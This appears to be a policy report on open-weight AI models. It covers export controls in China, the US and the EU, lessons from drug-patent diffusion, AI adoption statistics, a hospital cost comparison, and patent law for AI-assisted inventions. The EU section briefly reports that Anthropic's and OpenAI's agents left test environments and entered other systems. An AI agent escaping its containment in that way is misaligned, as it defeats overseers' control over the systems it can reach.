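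The tiers also depend on what competitors do. If another laboratory published the weights of a very strong hacking model, DeepSeek's next model might fall from L2 to L1 in that area and need only the standard assessment. If the closed laboratories moved far ahead, a model that DeepSeek would put in L3 today could be in L2 next year without being any safer. The red lines are a fixed limit, but they apply only to models in the upper two tiers.

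### What governments control

China's draft export rules of 16 October would prohibit the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). Companies would need a licence to export technology on a second list. The rules exempt access through an online service and technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licences.

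China's draft exempts hosted access, whereas the American order of June counted a foreigner's use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. The exemption fits the technical facts better if the aim is to keep the power to withdraw a model, since the weights stay with the developer. But it leaves a gap if the aim is to deny foreigners a dangerous capability, because people can misuse a model without holding its weights.

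Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, pending the final rules. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could lead Beijing to stop the release of model weights. He considers fear of dissidents a less likely reason, since the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public.

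The United States has no comparable rule for open models, and the August testing framework leaves them unrestricted after release. Critics disagree about what should come next. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open developers should have the same duty as closed ones to reduce foreseeable risks before release. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls on models and focusing on the companies that provide access to them.

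Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that controls work only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are a reasonable chokepoint for the largest open models, because few people can run a model with trillions of weights themselves. A government could order hosts within its borders to refuse suspicious customers or drop the model, but it couldn't reach hosts abroad. This approach works much less well for small models. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* predicts that large AI companies' safeguards will fail in the long term as cheap open models spread to people's own computers.

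The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model's weights under a free licence, along with information about its design and use. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks whether the weights are open or closed. The EU's voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and clear documentation before release, on the grounds that they can hardly monitor the models afterwards.

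Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Restricting a closed model would remove it from sale across the EU. Restricting an open model would bind its developer and European hosts, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them.

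The Commission's first investigations may concern closed developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal cases against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and entered other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have little power over a model before release, which for open weights is the only time an order can stop every copy.

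## How fast the benefits spread

Open release removes the need for a developer's permission and can lower prices, so it might be the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI. This idea can be tested on medicines, because drug patents expire on known dates and some countries used to let companies copy new drugs from the start.

### Why drugs reach some countries late

Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016), in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, tracked when 642 new drugs went on sale in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Many reached some countries late or never. Ten years after a drug's first sale anywhere, only 41% of the possible launches in other countries had happened. The cholesterol drug lovastatin reached Egypt in 1999, twelve years after its American approval.

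In each country where it sells a drug, a company must pay to win the regulator's approval, set up distribution, tell doctors about the drug and persuade the health service or insurers to cover it. These costs are much the same for the inventor and for a generic manufacturer.

If launching a drug in a country costs $5 million and the drug would earn $1 million a year there, a company with twelve years of patent protection left would make $7 million by launching, while one with four years left would lose $1 million. Where the drug has no patent, rivals can sell copies as soon as the first company has won approval and taught doctors to use it, so each company does better to wait for another to go first. A price cap that halves the yearly profit means a company needs ten years of exclusive sales to recover its costs instead of five.

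The data fit this reasoning. In countries without drug patents, it took eight years for a quarter of the possible launches to happen, compared with under 2.6 years in countries with long patents. Countries with long patents also tend to be richer, but after allowing for income, population and type of drug, the researchers estimated that a patent of at least 18 years on the drug itself shortened the delay by about 55%. Shorter patents on the drug made little difference, since about ten years usually pass between the patent application and approval. Strict price controls lengthened the delay by about 25%, and by more than 80% when the researchers allowed for the possibility that conditions in a country's drug market had shaped its policies. The effects held in poor and middle-income countries as well as rich ones.

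A launch counted when any version of the drug appeared, so a country without patents could have had early launches through copies alone. But an early launch helps only the patients who can get the drug. On access, Cockburn and colleagues cite a study of 59 countries by Kyle and Qian, in which patented drugs cost modestly more than others and sold in larger quantities.

An AI developer can launch a general chatbot in a hundred countries on the same day, without a clinical trial in each, so the finding applies weakly to such chatbots. It applies better to a medical assistant that needs a regulator's approval, tests in the local language and a contract with each hospital, because somebody has to pay for these before the first patient benefits.

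### When nobody promotes a cheap drug

Lakdawalla and Philipson (2012), in *Does Intellectual Property Restrict Output?*, found that use of a drug often fails to rise after its patent expires, and they point to reduced marketing. While a company has the market to itself, it profits from every prescription its sales staff win. Once pharmacists can fill those prescriptions with generics, most of the benefit of its marketing goes to competitors.

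Suppose 100,000 patients take a drug. Generic versions lower the price, which brings in 15,000 more patients, but sales visits to doctors stop and doctors prescribe the drug to 20,000 fewer. Use falls by 5,000 patients despite the lower price. The drop isn't always a loss, since marketing can also persuade doctors to prescribe a drug to people who would do as well without it.

Pills that prevent HIV infection are off patent, and the Global Fund, which finances HIV programmes in poorer countries, can buy a year's supply for about $45. *Lower Prevalence Countries Outside of South-Eastern Africa* nevertheless describes the roll-out as poor.

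### A licence that did speed adoption

Dolutegravir, an HIV treatment, spread much faster. It works quickly and has milder side effects than older drugs. Its maker, ViiV Healthcare, licensed it to the Medicines Patent Pool in 2014, a year after American approval. The World Health Organization added it to its list of essential medicines only in 2017, according to *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines*, so generic companies had about three years to prepare.

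*Advancing global health access through market shaping* (Wagner, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after the licence, donors and health agencies arranged a ceiling price for generic dolutegravir of about $75 per patient per year in 2017. The US aid agency USAID agreed to buy in advance from two generic manufacturers, which let them start production before individual countries placed orders. Other funders paid community organisations to speed up adoption. By July 2019, nearly 3.9 million people in 61 countries had access to the generic drug. By 2021, more than 22 million people in 110 low- and middle-income countries were taking dolutegravir, at under $40 a year.

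Several of the people who wrote that account work for organisations that took part, and no comparison group shows what would have happened without the licence. *Securing accelerated access to long‐acting injectable cabotegravir for HIV prevention* gives a lower figure of 18 million for 2021, but likewise credits the price agreement, international coordination, patient campaigning and planning within each country.

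Bryony Simmons and colleagues compared access to hepatitis C drugs in 19 countries with voluntary licences and 16 without, according to Imperial College London. Licences were associated with about 54 more people starting treatment each year for every 1,000 diagnosed. The review *TRIPS to Where?* adds that the effect took a few years to appear and then grew. Licences removed a legal obstacle for both hepatitis C drugs and dolutegravir, and with dolutegravir the donors did the work that a patent owner would otherwise have had a reason to do.

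Some companies promote free model weights because they can earn money from products and services that use them. In June 2026 Microsoft was considering an adapted version of DeepSeek V4 for its workplace tool Copilot Cowork, as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Liang (2026), in *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount*). If it went ahead, Microsoft's large sales force would be promoting a model the company got for free. Companies are less likely to promote such models to a rural clinic that cannot pay for software.

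### Who uses AI, and where

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts anonymous usage data from its own platforms for each country's devices, internet access and population. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the latest from RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026).

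| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

The divide is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but this is mostly because the North started higher. The share of users grew by about a quarter in both groups over the whole period (26% in the North and 24% in the South).

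The United States builds the best models but ranked 21st in the share of working-age people using AI in the second quarter of 2026 (33.0%), according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). It was far behind the United Arab Emirates (73.3%) and Singapore (64.3%). The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its government was using AI in public services years before ChatGPT appeared.

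South Korea's rise in AI use depended largely on closed models. On the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. As the models improved in Korean, the share of people using AI grew from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. A craze for ChatGPT's cartoon-style images and new government programmes also helped, so the effect of better Korean alone is uncertain.

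The developers' own data show a similar pattern by income. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Israel's share of use was about seven times its share of that population, and Nigeria's was about a fifth. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users, published the same month, found that use was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though from a much lower starting point.

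DeepSeek reached places that American companies do not serve. Microsoft put its share of the market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and estimated that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft attributes its spread to the chatbot being free, needing no credit card, and being promoted by Huawei and other Chinese companies through telecoms partnerships. The chatbot hardly spread in Israel and South Korea, where people already had services that suited them.

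This is limited evidence for open weights, because DeepSeek could have gained most of these users while keeping its weights secret. DeepSeek hosts its own chatbot, just as OpenAI hosts ChatGPT. The licence mattered more to companies that wanted to sell the model themselves, such as Huawei, which has offered DeepSeek through its cloud service in South Africa.

The country figures are also least certain where DeepSeek is strongest. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft lacks enough data for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa and gives them their region's average. It adds that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

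### Four brakes on diffusion

High prices, legal barriers, a shortage of computing power and the slow reorganisation of work can each delay the spread of AI, and open weights affect these obstacles very differently.

Open weights reduce legal and regional restrictions on access more than they reduce other barriers to the spread of AI. A company in Minsk or Havana that cannot open an account with an American developer can still download an open-weight model. But its country may be unable to import the chips needed to run a large one.

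Prices also fall, as the marketplace data showed, but someone still has to pay for the computing. A free chatbot costs a student less than running free model weights, because the chatbot's owner pays for the servers. That free access lasts only as long as the owner is willing to pay.

Open weights let users choose whose computers to run a model on, but users still need access to computing power. The European Union hosts 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing and the United States about 75%, according to *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by CFG, a European think tank. Smaller models ease the shortage. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less. By late November 2026, it had not published a newer estimate for consumer hardware.

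A year's delay is short compared with the twelve years lovastatin took to reach Egypt. But most people do not own such a chip, and the best open models have become far too large to run on one. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises developing countries to adapt small, cheap models to local languages and needs. It also lists unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and a lack of skills among the obstacles, and a smaller model helps with only some of these.

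Reorganising work is probably the slowest of the four. The economic historian Paul David described a precedent in 1990. When American factories first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, decades after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. A company that adopts AI likewise has to decide which tasks to hand over, who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes.

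Open weights do little to help small companies adopt AI and can make it harder. CFG notes that a closed developer sells its model together with safety tools, help with legal compliance and software for running it, none of which come with a downloaded model. Small and medium-sized European companies already lag, with AI adoption at 17% against 55% for European enterprises generally, according to CFG. A cheap model that a company can adapt to its own work helps only if the company employs someone who can adapt it.

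### Governments that want to host their own models

Many governments now talk of "AI sovereignty", by which they usually mean that no foreign company or state should be able to cut off or dictate their use of AI. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that many of these governments favour open weights because they can run the models themselves, adapt them and pay less. Singapore builds its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen. Ukraine is adapting Google's open-weight Gemma into a national language model, as its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026).

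The American order that took Fable offline in June 2026 strengthened this demand. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop the program held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the order. It reports that governments abroad worried less about the model's dangerous abilities than about an American "kill switch". It also found that many national projects lack funding and expertise, and that few governments have worked out which tasks need a frontier model and which a less capable model could handle.

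CNAS, which wants American companies to win these contracts, proposes confidential computing as an alternative. The cloud company runs the model on its own machines but cannot see the data, and the government pays extra. CNAS also warns that keeping everything inside one country is fragile. When Iranian strikes disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, the country's rules on where data may be kept limited the use of backups abroad.

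A government with its own copy of a model still depends on the developer for the next version. CFG argues that adopting Chinese weights uncritically replaces one dependency with another, and that the French developer Mistral's models trail the leading American and Chinese ones by six to 12 months while costing more per token. In July, Chinese officials discussed restrictions that went as far as barring the public release of the most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and the draft export rules followed in October. American suppliers can also change course, as Meta did in April.

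A model that was six months behind the frontier when its supplier stopped releasing weights would be two years behind after another 18 months. The Tony Blair Institute advises against training a national model from scratch, since that too would soon become obsolete. Countries can protect themselves better by keeping what they could reuse with another model, such as local training data, test questions and the software that connects the model to public services. Ukraine could use its data to adapt a different model if Google stopped releasing Gemma, although it would have to repeat the training and the tests.

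### A hospital system's choice

Suppose a health ministry wants AI to draft letters and summarise records for 10,000 hospital staff. Each makes 40 requests a day on 250 working days a year, and each request takes 5,000 tokens, so the staff use 500 billion tokens a year. A closed service charges $4 per million tokens, plus 25% for confidential computing. All these figures, and those in the table, are invented.

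| Yearly cost | Closed service | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for use | $2.0 million | none |
| Confidential computing | $0.5 million | none |
| Servers, spread over four years | none | $0.8 million |
| Electricity, cooling and space | none | $0.2 million |
| Engineers | $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
| Filters, security and monitoring | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Second site in case the first fails | in the fees | $0.5 million |
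| Testing and adapting new versions | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Connection to patient records | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Staff training | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| **Total** | **$3.9 million** | **$4.0 million** |

The service and the self-hosted model cost almost the same at this volume, but the cost of the service depends more on use. If staff make half as many requests, the service costs about $2.7 million and the self-hosted model still costs $4.0 million. If they make twice as many, the service costs $6.4 million and the self-hosted model still costs $4.0 million, provided the servers can cope. A ministry that is unsure how much its staff will use AI should therefore start with a service.

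The ministry could also pay a cloud company to run the open model. If the company charged a third of the closed model's price and all else stayed the same, the total would be about $2.2 million. The ministry would not control the servers, but it could move the same model to another host if the first raised its prices or closed the ministry's account. This is often the better choice, unless the law requires patient records to stay on the ministry's own machines.

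The cost of being cut off depends on how much the staff rely on the tool. If it saves each of them 20 minutes a day and their time is worth $40 an hour, the total saving is about $133,000 a day. A three-week suspension like Fable's would cost about $2 million in lost time. At a 5% chance each year, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, too little to justify self-hosting unless patients would come to harm while the system was down.

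The time saved is worth about $33 million a year, more than eight times the cost of either option. If the open model saved two minutes a day less than the closed one, the ministry would lose $3.3 million a year, nearly as much as the system costs. If only half the staff used the tool, it would lose over $16 million a year. So the ministry has more to gain from choosing a model that works well in its wards, training its staff and changing their routines than from finding the cheapest way to run the model.

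## Who owns what AI invents

A hospital that uses AI to draft letters has little reason to care who owns them, but a company that uses the same model to find a drug earns a return only if it can stop others from selling copies. If AI comes to design many new drugs, materials and programs, the rights to those products could be worth more than the rights to the models.

### Why a patent needs a human inventor

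Stephen Thaler built an AI system called DABUS and applied for patents around the world on inventions that Thaler said DABUS made alone. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the American patent appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Courts in Britain, Germany, Australia and several other countries have taken the same view.

Those rulings leave open the more common case, in which a person and a model work together. Under American law, inventorship depends on who "conceived" the invention, meaning who had a specific, settled idea of the solution, complete enough that putting it into practice takes only ordinary skill. A goal or a research plan is not enough.

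In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention, the test used to decide which people on a team are joint inventors. It withdrew that advice in November 2025. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the joint-inventor test only between people and treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. Someone who works alone with a model must have conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on the Patent Docs blog, think the guidance leaves the law unchanged but tells examiners to interpret it more generously.

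The office also presumes that the people an applicant names are the real inventors. According to a Substack essay by amade, the law professor Dennis Crouch has compared this to "don't ask, don't tell", since the law requires a human to have conceived the invention but the office checks only that a human has signed.

The European Patent Office (EPO) also requires a human inventor but expects less of that person. Thaler tried again there by entering his own name on the form and attaching a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention. The EPO Boards of Appeal rejected the application in *T 0528/25* (2026) because the two documents contradicted each other. They added that an applicant can name a person who made a causal contribution to an invention developed with AI, and that the office does not check whether the name is accurate. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that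 the type and intensity of the human contribution are not decisive.

### A drug that a model proposed

In 2024 the USPTO published a hypothetical case, *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*. A professor wants a drug that attacks a mutated protein in prostate cancer. A colleague runs about 20,000 known compounds through a model that predicts how tightly each will bind to the protein. The professor picks the best six, and a postdoctoral researcher makes and tests them. The most promising one also binds to the normal protein, which would cause side effects, so the professor and the postdoctoral researcher alter its structure until it binds more selectively.

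The USPTO concluded that those two had invented the new compound. The colleague who ran the model had used only ordinary skill, and the data scientist who trained it was not working on this problem. In a second version, the colleague builds a new model for the project, the professor specifies the properties the drug should have, and the model designs the compound. The USPTO counted the professor and the colleague as inventors in this version because they had built the model to solve that particular problem.

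The 2025 guidance withdrew the reasoning behind those answers, and neither version covers the simplest case, in which a chemist asks a general-purpose model for compounds that block a certain protein. The model proposes 20 new structures, and the chemist makes and tests them all. The company then applies for a patent on the one that works, which the chemist chose but did not think of or change.

*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) discusses two older rulings with opposite outcomes. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the first researcher to confirm that a compound worked was not its inventor, because someone else had already thought of the structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had previously thought of the active structure, and the researcher who identified it among several was the inventor.

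If a court treats the model as only a tool, nobody conceived the compound before the chemist did, and the chemist wins as in *Bergendahl*. If it treats the model's proposal like a human colleague's, the chemist is in the position of the researcher in *MacMillan*, and the compound has no legal inventor. The USPTO prefers the first reading, but its guidance does not bind the courts.

| What the chemist did | United States | European Patent Office |
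|---|---|---|
| Asked for a drug for a disease and filed the first answer | Probably not an inventor | Arguably an inventor |
| Tested 20 proposals and chose one | Unsettled | Probably an inventor |
| Altered the chosen compound to reduce side effects | Inventor | Inventor |

Cooley (2026) tells companies designing antibodies with AI that a person has to contribute intellectually to at least one element of what the patent claims, and that operating the tool or accepting its output is not enough.

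An error in naming the inventors can invalidate a patent. Courts can usually correct it by adding an omitted inventor, but in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (2026) nobody could find the missing inventor, and the court held the patent invalid. Goldstein and Holman argue that a patent resting on an AI's idea could not be corrected, because an AI cannot be added as an inventor. A generic manufacturer would have a strong reason to challenge a successful drug's patent on this ground, and a chemist's exchanges with the AI would be obvious evidence.

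Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that investors should price AI-assisted inventions to reflect the risk that a court will invalidate their patents. For instance, a patent worth $1 billion if secure is worth about $850 million if it has a 15% chance of being struck down.

Goldstein and Holman, who work at a patent law firm, want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. That would remove the risk, but it assumes that society should grant these patents.

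### Text, pictures and software

American copyright law also requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright in a picture made by another of Thaler's systems, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make the user an author. It does protect human choices in selecting and arranging machine-made material, and it registered one image that its maker had modified over 35 rounds. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) note in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* that Britain, by contrast, allows copyright in computer-generated works and that China seems to recognise it too.

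Under the American rule, a company that has a model write a program with little human input may have no copyright in the code. It could still keep the code on its own servers and sell access, but it would then depend on secrecy, as a closed developer does for its weights.

### When ideas become cheap

In *Patents after the Invention Machine* (2026), De Rassenfosse argues that the debate over inventors misses the main problem. AI sharply lowers the cost of producing each additional candidate invention, so patents may become windfalls that reward companies for inventions that would have appeared anyway.

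Suppose a company could use an AI model to design a better door hinge for $10,000 and buy the tools to make it for $90,000. It would earn $300,000 by being the first to sell the hinge, or $3 million with a 20-year patent. It would make the hinge either way, so the patent only transfers $2.7 million from buyers to the company and prices some buyers out. If engineers had needed $1 million to design the same hinge, the company would have gone ahead only with the patent.

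Drugs are different because finding the compound is only part of the cost. The drug project described earlier cost $500 million and needed nearly 17 years of exclusivity to break even. If $100 million of that went to finding the compound and AI can now do it almost for free, the company still has to spend $400 million on testing and approval, and needs a little over 13 years of exclusivity. If AI also raised the chance of success from 50% to 60% by picking better candidates, the company would need about 11 years. De Rassenfosse accepts this point and wants any reform to preserve incentives in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology.

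*AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2024) uses the history of American government patents to support protecting development. Before 1980, federal agencies usually kept the patents on research they had funded and licensed them to anyone. Companies had taken up fewer than 5% of the agencies' 28,000 patents, compared with 25% to 30% of those the government had let companies keep. The comparison probably overstates the effect of ownership, since companies would have been most eager to own inventions they already planned to use. But it fits the cancer trials, where private companies avoided research that left them little time to sell the result.

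They also ask who would build an AI to invent things if nobody could patent its inventions. This is a serious concern for specialists such as Insilico Medicine, which earn most of their return from drugs. Insilico reported using AI to find both a new target for treating lung fibrosis and a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. The concern is weaker for general-purpose models, whose developers also earn money from office workers and programmers.

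The windfall argument depends on whether invention actually becomes cheap in each field. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel pointed out in 2024 that technical ideas had been getting more expensive to find, citing a 2020 study that predates today's models. In a 2025 antibiotic project that Goldstein and Holman describe, an AI model generated nearly 30 million candidate molecules, from which the team chose 22 to make and test. One of them, DN1, worked well against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Generating the candidates may have been cheap, but making and testing the compounds still took laboratory work.

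### Ways to change the bargain

Refusing patents to AI-generated inventions would remove the windfall in theory, but companies would respond by hiding the AI's role. When the USPTO began giving business-method applications an extra review in 2000, applicants reworded them to avoid it. Separate patent rules for AI-generated inventions could also distort research. A company choosing between hiring pharmacologists and using an AI system should pick whichever finds a vaccine more efficiently, not whichever earns the better patent.

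Existing patent law might already exclude some AI inventions, because an invention can't be patented if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious. Once ordinary engineers use AI, examiners will have to assume that this hypothetical person has it too. Many ideas that are easy to find with AI will then fail the test, even if their inventors didn't use it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman warn that it may be hard to say what a "normally skilled" AI system could have found.

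This solution works better for hinges than for drugs. If any chemist's model could propose a compound, the compound might be too obvious to patent, yet somebody would still have to pay $400 million to test it. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman suggest that in an extreme case, where everyone could know every useful compound, governments could auction the exclusive right to develop each one, as they do with radio frequencies. Budish and colleagues proposed starting exclusivity when a regulator approves a drug, which would also reward the testing instead of the idea. The United States already gives new drugs a limited version of this, generally five years for a conventional drug and 12 for a biological one.

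For other inventions, they propose that a patent office could certify a particular AI system after checking that it reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. Its owner would then get quick patents on the system's output, but these would expire sooner or the owner would have to license them on fair terms. Owners could still use the slower ordinary route for their best inventions. The advantage is that applicants would sort themselves by choosing a route, but certification could also help large companies build up patents faster. Another obstacle is TRIPS, the international agreement that requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. They do not claim to know which design is best.

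### Mass filing and mass publication

AI could make inventing so easy that patent offices are overwhelmed with applications, even if most of the inventions are worth little. In the 1990s, when new technology made it easy to sequence DNA, companies applied for patents on huge numbers of gene fragments. The US patent office (USPTO) estimated that one examiner would need 90 years to review the queue. It responded by requiring applicants to explain what the gene did.

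The USPTO received about 650,000 patent applications of all kinds in the 2021 financial year. A single company whose model produced 1,000 a day would add 365,000 a year. At roughly $2,000 each in basic office fees, these would cost the company about $730 million a year, which is some deterrent. *AI-Generated Inventions* also lists the option of raising fees as a company's portfolio grows, which would strengthen the deterrent.

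The cost of writing patent applications is already falling. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers for Google and Meta said experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted applications in blind tests. More patents would mean more overlapping rights, which manufacturers have to license one by one. It would also be cheaper to assemble a portfolio for companies that make no products and earn their money by suing manufacturers.

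Someone could instead publish machine-made inventions without patenting them. A public idea is no longer new, so nobody else can patent it, and it can make similar ideas too obvious to patent. A project called All Prior Art has tried this with computer-generated descriptions. A publication blocks a patent on the same invention only if it explains enough for a skilled reader to make it, which a random mixture of technical phrases does not. A capable model could write descriptions that meet this standard.

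Mass publication would keep hinges and software free for everyone to use, but it could do harm in medicine. If somebody published the structures of a million plausible drugs, with working instructions for making them, a company might be unable to patent any of the compounds and so decline to pay for trials. A competitor could do this to spoil a rival's research.

There is little evidence yet of either kind of flood. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) covers an annual count by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, but the count is of patents on AI technology, not on things that AI invented. Applicants do not have to tell the patent office how much AI contributed, so nobody can count AI-generated inventions directly. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman recommend requiring applicants to disclose this, though the requirement would work only if disclosure did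 not endanger the patent.

### Whether developers claim a share

Patent law gives an AI developer little claim to its customers' inventions. A 2024 USPTO example did not count people who merely train, own or maintain a general model as inventors. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) thinks the new guidance makes AI's creators even less likely to count as co-inventors, although engineers who work with scientists on a particular drug might still qualify.

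Developers can still ask for a share of a discovery's value by contract. Under the standard terms, an ordinary subscriber owes OpenAI or Anthropic nothing for a discovery made with their models. But Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that licensing, IP-based agreements and prices tied to results would let the company share in the value its models create in fields such as drug discovery.

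A developer could earn more from a share of an invention's value than from selling tokens. If a drug company spends $2 million on tokens to find a compound worth $500 million, the developer receives 0.4% of the value, while a 3% share would bring it $15 million. The drug company would accept that only if no rival model could do the job for the price of the tokens. If the share depended on how much the model contributed, the bill would also be evidence that the customer did not conceive the invention. A fixed percentage of sales would partly avoid this problem.

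Some AI companies work on drugs themselves. Insilico owns its drug candidates. Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, designs drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis under agreements from January 2024. It received $82.5 million upfront and could receive up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects meet their goals. The drug companies provide the trials, regulatory experience and sales force, the complementary assets that a model developer lacks.

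### How open weights change the bargain

When a chemist downloads a model and runs it on a laboratory's own computers, the developer cannot see a resulting discovery or charge by use. The developer could write a claim on discoveries into its licence, but to enforce that claim it would have to learn of the discovery and then persuade a court that it has rights in the weights to license. Running the model locally also keeps the chemist's unpatented idea inside the laboratory.

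With an open model, the chemist keeps more of the value of a discovery but may find it harder to patent. When everyone in a field can download a strong model, an examiner has good reason to assume that a person of ordinary skill uses it, which can make an invention look obvious. Anyone can also use the model to publish ideas in bulk, and those publications can block later patents. Open weights would push routine inventions towards the public domain and make the exception for drugs more important.

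Closed models carry the opposite risk. Most countries, including the United States, generally give a patent to whoever files first. A developer that keeps its best model to itself for six months could use that time to search a field and patent what it finds, provided its scientists contribute enough to count as inventors. The patents could last for 20 years, even though the developer's lead over rival models would end within months.
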